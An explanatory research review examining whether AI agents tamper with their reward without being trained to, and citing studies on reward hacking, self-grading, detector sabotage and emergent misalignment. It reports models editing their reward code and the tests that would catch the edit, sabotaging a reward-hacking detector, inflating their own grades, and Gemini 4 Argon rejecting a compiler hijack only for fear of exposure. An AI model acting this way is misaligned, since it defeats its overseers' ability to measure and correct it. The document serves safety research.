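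The drop from 45% to 31% after filtering is evidence that ordinary writing about AI can make a model worse. The evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm is weaker. The stories raised the misaligned share by only six percentage points in the situations they covered and not at all elsewhere. After post-training, the model trained on them even did better than the one trained only on ordinary texts.

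These models were too small to carry out long tasks, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Each version was trained on 340 million tokens about good AIs, bad AIs or neither, then underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

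The versions still answered the two-choice questions in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the version that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. On tasks, including coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly. If the model simply imitated the AIs it read about, it should have behaved better after reading about good ones and worse after reading about bad ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may instead have made the model more attentive to the problem.

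Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got stronger results at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one of their tests, the model is in charge of a company's email and discovers that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Training on a mix of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why) and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning.

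The two companies' results may differ partly because of the training that followed the reading. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, which could have strengthened what the model learned from the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also included more of the reasons for good behaviour.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included more of the assistant's ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked just as well as training on 28 times as much data about assistants who were tempted themselves.

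But blackmail is not reward tampering, and Kutasov and colleagues do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages it.

### When new texts contradict old ones

Condemning reward tampering can also do harm. If a model has learned that only bad AIs cheat, and training then teaches it to cheat, it may behave like a bad AI in other ways too. Similarly, someone who believes that only worthless people use drugs, and then tries one, might conclude that they are worthless.

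*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), which reproduces work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that models which learned to reward hack during coding training also became misaligned in other situations. Adding one line to the training instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable cut this wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the models still hacked more than 99% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining links reward hacking with misalignment, and that giving permission keeps the link from taking effect.

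Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to break the link in advance. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Then they gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. One way to cheat was to end the program before any test ran, which counts as tampering by the definitions used here.

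After reading the documents, the model defended reward hacking, even in a debate, and learned to hack sooner. But once it had learned, it became more misaligned than a version that had not read them. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the other version. Giving the model permission to hack in its instructions worked much better, as it had for Anthropic.

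The same method worked when it did not have to contradict pretraining. Jose and Stastny wrote another set of documents, in which reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents that then learned to hack more often answered ethical questions by judging actions this way. The documents could add a link between reward hacking and another trait but not override an existing one, at least with one model, one set of problems and 200 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining.

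A model's stated values can also be a poor guide to its choices. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose crews for a fictional shipping business. One model trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when it costs them money, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, this version still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model could likewise condemn reward tampering when asked and still tamper.

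### Forecast or imitation

Reading about reward tampering could change a model's forecast of what tampering would lead to, which the model then evaluates according to its motives, or it could change the character the model imitates. The comparison with a person who thinks about cocaine and refuses it fits only the first case. In the second, the model would be more like someone who refuses only because people like them don't take drugs.

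The documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment mixed forecasts about reward with descriptions of Claude's character. Some included the forecast that reward hacking is the most efficient way to get reward and the claim that Claude always hacks when it has the chance. The documents about an honest Claude included the forecast that doing what users want is the best way to get reward, and the claim that Claude never cheats. After reading them, the largest model reasoned about reward more often but hacked less. It may have acted on the forecast, but the description of Claude could also explain the drop in hacking.

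Some of the other results point to imitation. In Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, although the consequences of misbehaving were the same. Baines and colleagues found that their documents worked less well when they replaced examples of AIs following certain rules with general descriptions. Tice and colleagues asked what an AI assistant would do, and the added documents had shown what AIs did in many of the same situations, so their questions measure little besides imitation.

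Imitation is a weaker explanation for why stories about good and bad AIs had such similar effects at OpenAI, or why thousands of examples of good behaviour helped so much less when they left out the reasons. But an imitator might also copy a character's reasoning, so the second result does not rule out imitation.

A model's own reasoning also does not establish whether reward is its goal. Turner notes that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be speaking loosely, repeating what AIs say in its training data, using reward as a means to something else, or pursuing reward for its own sake.

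### A test with the characters removed

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate a forecast of reward from the imitation of described behaviour. Working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, they wrote documents about what different authorities want, without describing how AI models behave. They trained two copies of a model on opposite claims. One copy read that the grader, the program that scores its work, rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The measure of reward-seeking is

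(rate of dishonesty when the grader rewards finishing) − (rate of dishonesty when the grader rewards honesty)

Both copies read that one authority favours honesty and the other favours finishing, so a model that copied whatever it saw praised should behave much the same in both cases. Including the second authority also fixes a problem that spoiled earlier versions of the test, where models that read about one authority's wishes assumed the others wanted the same.

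Højmark and colleagues tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding work only by breaking the promise. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap was 78 points, up from 16.

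The same trend appeared in morally neutral choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. Two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more than the original models did. On one coding choice, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

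These results are the best evidence so far that a language model can act on a forecast of reward that it got only from text. The late version of o3 broke this promise without first being rewarded for breaking it. But its motives were very different from those of a person who refuses cocaine, because the prospect of reward made it more willing to act. All the versions of o3 had the same pretraining, so reading alone cannot explain the change during reinforcement learning, though the thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning strengthened may have come from reading.

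The test was limited to a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the models did not always recall what they had read. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Finally, the test looked at whether a model would break a promise in order to please its grader, which is different from tampering with the grader.

The test also does not rule out one kind of imitation, because a model that had learned to play a reward-hungry AI would follow the grader too. Researchers could separate what a model predicts from what it thinks AIs do by writing four sets of documents that vary the two independently. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

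| What the documents describe | Forecast, judged by a wish for reward | Forecast, judged by a wish to do the task | Imitation of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering pays, and AIs do it | Tampers | Does not tamper | Tampers |
| Tampering pays, but AIs don't do it | Tampers | Does not tamper | Does not tamper |
| Tampering doesn't pay, but AIs do it | Does not tamper | Does not tamper | Tampers |
| Tampering doesn't pay, and AIs don't do it | Does not tamper | Does not tamper | Does not tamper |

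Stories about AI might be why a model seeks reward, even if it tampers only when tampering increases its reward. Testing this requires a model trained on almost no text about AI. If that model became as sensitive to its grader as o3 did, stereotypes about AI could not be the main cause. Turner has proposed a similar test of whether reward training alone can produce a reward optimizer. Tice and colleagues' filtered model could be a starting point, but it is probably too weak for tasks like the one with the promise. Training a more capable one would be expensive, since even their small models each took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

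## Whether trained agents tamper without having been rewarded for tampering

Someone who has never taken cocaine has never received any of its reward, but an AI in training may not be in that position, because its reward usually differs slightly from the task it is meant to measure and the agent constantly encounters the differences. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, raised this objection in the replies to Turner's 2022 essay. He argued that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to care about the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

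### Small mismatches instead of one dose

Another participant in the discussion argued that the comparison with cocaine would hold if the only mismatch were a huge one, such as seizing control of the reward, because an agent could go through training without encountering it. But they added that a language model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest.

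Suppose a model can answer plainly, for an average rating of 1.00, or flatter the user a little, for 1.02. It starts out equally likely to do either and learns by the policy-gradient rule described earlier, with η at 0.1. Before each update it subtracts its average reward, as trainers commonly do, so that only differences count. If p is the probability of flattery, the logarithm of the odds of flattery rises on average by

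2 × 0.1 × p(1 − p) × 0.02

per answer. After about 3,300 answers, the model flatters nine times in ten. In the earlier example, the drug gave ten times the reward of work, but a learner with a one-in-a-million chance of taking it would probably not do so in 100,000 episodes. A 2% advantage that comes up half the time is much easier to learn.

So far this model has learned only to flatter. But the mismatches may vary, so that one rater likes flattery, another likes long answers, and a program checks only three test cases. A model that works out what each grader rewards will then do better than a model with any single habit, and training will strengthen that reasoning. This might be why the late version of o3 in the previous section followed its grader so closely, but nobody has shown that mismatches were the cause.

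A person can avoid cocaine by never trying it, but not if every meal contains a trace of it. Errors in an agent's reward are like those traces, and designers cannot easily remove them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) treats a perfectly specified reward as impossible in practice, and adds that optimising even a slightly wrong reward can produce arbitrarily bad behaviour.

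Byrnes replied that early in training, the agent may get reward when it finishes the task, so it might come to like finishing the task, getting reward, or both. He thinks it is hard to predict which. If it ends up caring mostly about the task, and by then understands its situation, it can avoid cases where the two differ, just as he avoids addictive drugs.

He conceded that constant small mismatches favour an agent that pursues reward if all else is equal. It may not be, because training often includes *regularisation*, a pressure towards some policies regardless of their reward. One common form penalises a model for moving away from its original answer probabilities. With the usual measure of that distance, training ends up shifting the log-odds by the difference in reward divided by the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 0.1, the log-odds in the example would shift by 0.02 / 0.1 =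 0.2, and the model would flatter about 55% of the time.

The same penalty would do little to keep a learner off a drug that gives 10 where work gives 1. The shift would be 9 / 0.1 = 90, enough to overcome starting odds of one in a million if the learner ever sampled the drug. Incomplete exploration can therefore protect an agent from a large, rare reward but not from small, frequent ones, while this kind of regularisation does the opposite.

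In the reply, Byrnes also assumes that an agent protects its values by avoiding the reward that would change them. A reader asked what an agent would do if it liked raspberries but expected to be rewarded for getting blueberries. It could avoid blueberries so that training doesn't teach it to want them, or collect them so that training leaves it unchanged.

Byrnes thinks this depends on how the agent learns. If each reward immediately strengthens particular desires, as he thinks happens in people, the agent should avoid blueberries. If training favours the policies that earned the most over whole episodes, the agent may do better to collect them, because a policy that earns little gets replaced. Language models are typically rewarded after a whole answer or task, which is closer to the second case. A model that understood this might tamper to keep goals unrelated to reward.

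### A chance to edit the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic directly tested whether a model would tamper without being taught to. They trained a language model similar to Claude 2 on a series of tasks with flaws it could exploit, starting with easy exploits. In the first task, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in the next by flattering the user's work. In later tasks, a checklist affected its reward, and it could edit the list to mark unfinished work as done.

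In the last task, which the researchers kept out of training, the model could open what looked like the code for its own training, including the function that computed its reward. The user asked only how many training steps had run. The model edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. In 7 of the 45, it also changed the tests that would have caught the edit.

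A control model trained only to be helpful made no such edit in 100,000 trials. At a rate of one in 730, it would have made about 137, so chance cannot explain the difference. Something in the series of tasks had made the other model more willing to tamper.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, which reduced tampering with the reward code but did not eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training alongside the flawed tasks did not prevent tampering either.

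Turner sees the experiment as support for his view. In his account, Anthropic tried to nudge the model step by step towards changing its reward function, but the model almost never did, even though the function was clearly broken. He counts only 8 edits, close to the 7 that also got past the tests. On either count, the model falls far short of what he calls a reward optimizer, a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task.

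But the argument from cocaine concerns whether an agent will leave alone a reward it has never received, and one in 730 is not a negligible chance that it won't. If the same model had then been trained for 10,000 episodes in which edits actually raised its reward, it would have made an edit in about 14 of them at that rate, and the reward would have made further edits more likely. The learner with a one-in-a-million chance of taking the drug was much less likely to receive the reward that would start such a habit.

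The 32,723 trials without an edit are also weak evidence about the model's motives. The user's question was unrelated to the reward function, so in many trials the model may not have considered changing it. A better test of refusal would count only the trials in which the model considered the edit and decided against it.

How far the model had to generalise depends on how one classifies the checklist. Denison and colleagues treat the whole series as increasingly serious specification gaming. But by the definitions used here, editing a checklist that determines reward is already tampering with the input to the reward function, so the model had been rewarded for one kind of tampering before it tried another. The comparable person in the cocaine case has already used a milder stimulant. Among Americans, people who had smoked marijuana were more likely to take cocaine when they had the chance.

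Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible". They use this label for evidence that points towards the danger but has serious limitations, and it is not a probability estimate. They accept that simple gaming can generalise to direct reward tampering and that standard remedies do not remove it, but the rates are low and they found no confirmation that it happens in natural conditions.

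### Tampering by agents that may not know it

Some models tamper in simple games without any training on them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of nine small grid games that other researchers had designed to test reinforcement learners. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent sees, and some also have a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The models saw the grid and the available actions, but were not told the goal or how the game gave reward.

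In the game closest to tampering, the agent waters tomatoes that keep drying out. When the agent stands on a square with a bucket, all the tomatoes look watered to it, and the observed reward depends on how they look. Standing there tampers with the input to the reward function.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
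| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The gap for the first three models suggests that they sometimes used the bucket. If they had understood what it did and were pursuing observed reward, they should have scored much closer to 55. They may have wandered onto the square or mistaken it for something useful.

Çağatan and Zhao found a clear case of such confusion in another game, where one square can cause the agent to be shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on the hidden measure, which rewards an agent for not resisting interruption. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the square for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded that it had picked the object up. A model can therefore appear safe because it misunderstands the game, and presumably it can also tamper for that reason.

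They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on four of the games. The tomato game was not one of the four, so these results concern specification gaming at most. Where the two rewards differed, training raised the observed reward but did not improve the hidden one and sometimes lowered it. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled on it before discovering the behaviour the designers wanted. Incomplete exploration, which can keep an agent away from a drug, here kept the models from learning the intended task.

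### Agents that had felt the reward

Training goes very differently when an agent can easily tamper by accident. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent's reward is the distance, along one direction, between two blocks on the floor. The agent can change this reward by pushing or carrying a block. Its task is to collect apples, most of which are worth 1 each, while a larger one behind a locked door is worth 10.

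An agent trained on the number from the blocks went straight to them and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Moving a block changed the number far more than any apple did. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, even though it also received the demonstrations through objects it could have moved.

A third agent received a score estimating the long-run value of each action, and tried to get the highest score at every step. It gathered apples as intended until an apple happened to lie next to a block, and then it picked up the block. It never made a special trip to tamper, but gathering apples brought it to a place where tampering immediately got a higher score. Christiano similarly objects that doing the work itself teaches the agent about the mismatches.

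Kumar and colleagues use this to explain why accidental tampering is less likely when the feedback depends on things the agent does not need to touch, and more likely when the task requires the agent to talk to the person who rates it. The likelihood also depends on how much a single action can do. A robot may need thousands of precise movements to reach its reward computer, whereas an agent that issues high-level instructions may need only one instruction. An agent that can run commands on a computer could delete its tests with a single line, so it may be much more likely to tamper while exploring than the complexity of the result suggests.

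Small language models behave like the block-carrying agent when they control their own grades. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. There were three conditions:

- In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer.
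- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the grade had no effect on its reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

The last condition makes cheating the best policy in theory. Suppose the model can always give itself a reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r, which is below 1. With a discount factor γ, cheating in every round is worth 1 / (1 − γ). Working honestly for one round and cheating from then on is worth at most r + γ / (1 − γ). A single honest round therefore loses at least 1 − r in reward, for any γ.

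That result describes an ideal reward maximiser, but training moved the models in the same direction. When Llama's reward came from its own grades of its article summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn both to do the task and to cheat.

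On summarisation, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when grades determined reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not affect it. So only about 0.37 of the inflation can be due to the reward. The rest may partly reflect a difference in scale, because "accuracy" here measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary. A reasonable summary in different words would score low, and a model could give it 0.75 without inflating the grade. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer was clear, there was little or no inflation unless it was rewarded.

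Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and a false grade does corrupt the measurement that produces the reward. By the definitions used here it is a mild form of tampering, since the designers let the model assign the grade. But it doesn't show that models tamper without having been rewarded for it. Both models could easily give a high grade by chance in the first few rounds, and the reward then strengthened the habit, so they were never in the position of a person who hasn't tried cocaine.

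### Models that companies train and sell

In the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about possible cheats and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks, where those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program before the tests could fail it. This was tampering, but the model learned to do it because it was rewarded.

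In a more relevant test, the researchers later asked the model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking. In 12% of trials it tried to make the detector less effective, although training had not rewarded such sabotage. Companies can use a detector to decide which answers earn reward, though it is not the reward process itself. The rate was far above Denison's one in 730, perhaps because this model had learned more serious cheating, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove this.

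Evidence from finished models mostly concerns specification gaming. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* notes that the reports companies publish with recent leading models show reward hacking. It also cites models trained against a judge, another language model that scores their answers. Some learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, some impersonated the judge, and some used their ability to act on a computer to get around it. Getting around a judge may be tampering, depending on the method, but these models had also learned from reward.

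According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Gray Swan is mainly concerned with models that pass a check without doing the task, so these figures are not rates of tampering.

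Gray Swan warns that even low rates of cheating add up, because agents may get many opportunities to cheat in a day. With 20 independent opportunities, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 15% chance of cheating at least once, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time has about a 57% chance.

Google said in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon had, in rare cases during training, tried to game its grading. Without details of each attempt, we count them as specification gaming. They happened while reward was still shaping the model.

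*Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on Google's safety report, quotes a case in which the model considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. The model decided against this because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The hijack would have been tampering if the compiler also built the tests.

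This resembles a considered refusal of cocaine more closely than anything in Denison's experiment does. Argon predicted a consequence and rejected the action because of it, and the prediction must have come from what it had learned about AI research. But the reason it gave was the risk of being found out. A model with no other reason to refuse might act differently if it thought nobody would find out, like the traveller who avoids drugs only because people at home would disapprove. Mowshowitz reports that Argon was also much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested.

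It is also unclear how much of such behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. A team at Google DeepMind found that most of the safety-related properties it examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and from training on example answers. Its tests included a programming problem in which the model could cheat. If the same is true of tampering, a low rate in a finished model would not show that reward training is harmless. That rate would have to be compared with the same model's rate before reward training.

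### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner has set out in advance what would count against his prediction. Someone must publish a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without the finished task and the finished task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
2. This comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so.
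3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

None of the experiments described here meets all three conditions. The table compares those that come closest and also shows whether reward had already trained the behaviour.

| Agent | Interfered with reward | More than 70% of the time | Diverse tasks | Already rewarded for it |
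|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denison's model | Yes | No | No | Only for related behaviour |
| Block-carrying agent in Kumar and colleagues | Yes | Apparently | No | Yes |
| Llama summarising in Africa and Ting | Yes, with false grades | Apparently | No | Yes |
| Late version of o3 | No, it followed its grader | Yes, in one task | Mostly coding | Not for breaking that promise |

None of these agents faced quite the choice Turner describes, either. The block-carrying agent could have had apples, but apples also brought reward. To test his first condition, an experimenter would have to offer the agent a finished task that leaves the reward unchanged, and repeat the offer in many different settings.

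Turner also made a stronger prediction, that reward training alone would not produce such a system. To refute it, the result must also hold in a model that has read nothing about AI, or persist after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs are removed, or come with convincing evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause.

Turner's conditions do not require the tampering to be untaught, so a model that discovered tampering during ordinary training, was rewarded for it, and then chose it in most settings would prove him wrong. That result would not be evidence against the argument from cocaine, which concerns agents that have never received the reward. Denison's model tampered far too rarely to count against Turner's prediction, but it is evidence against the argument from cocaine because it shows that an agent can seek a reward it has never had.
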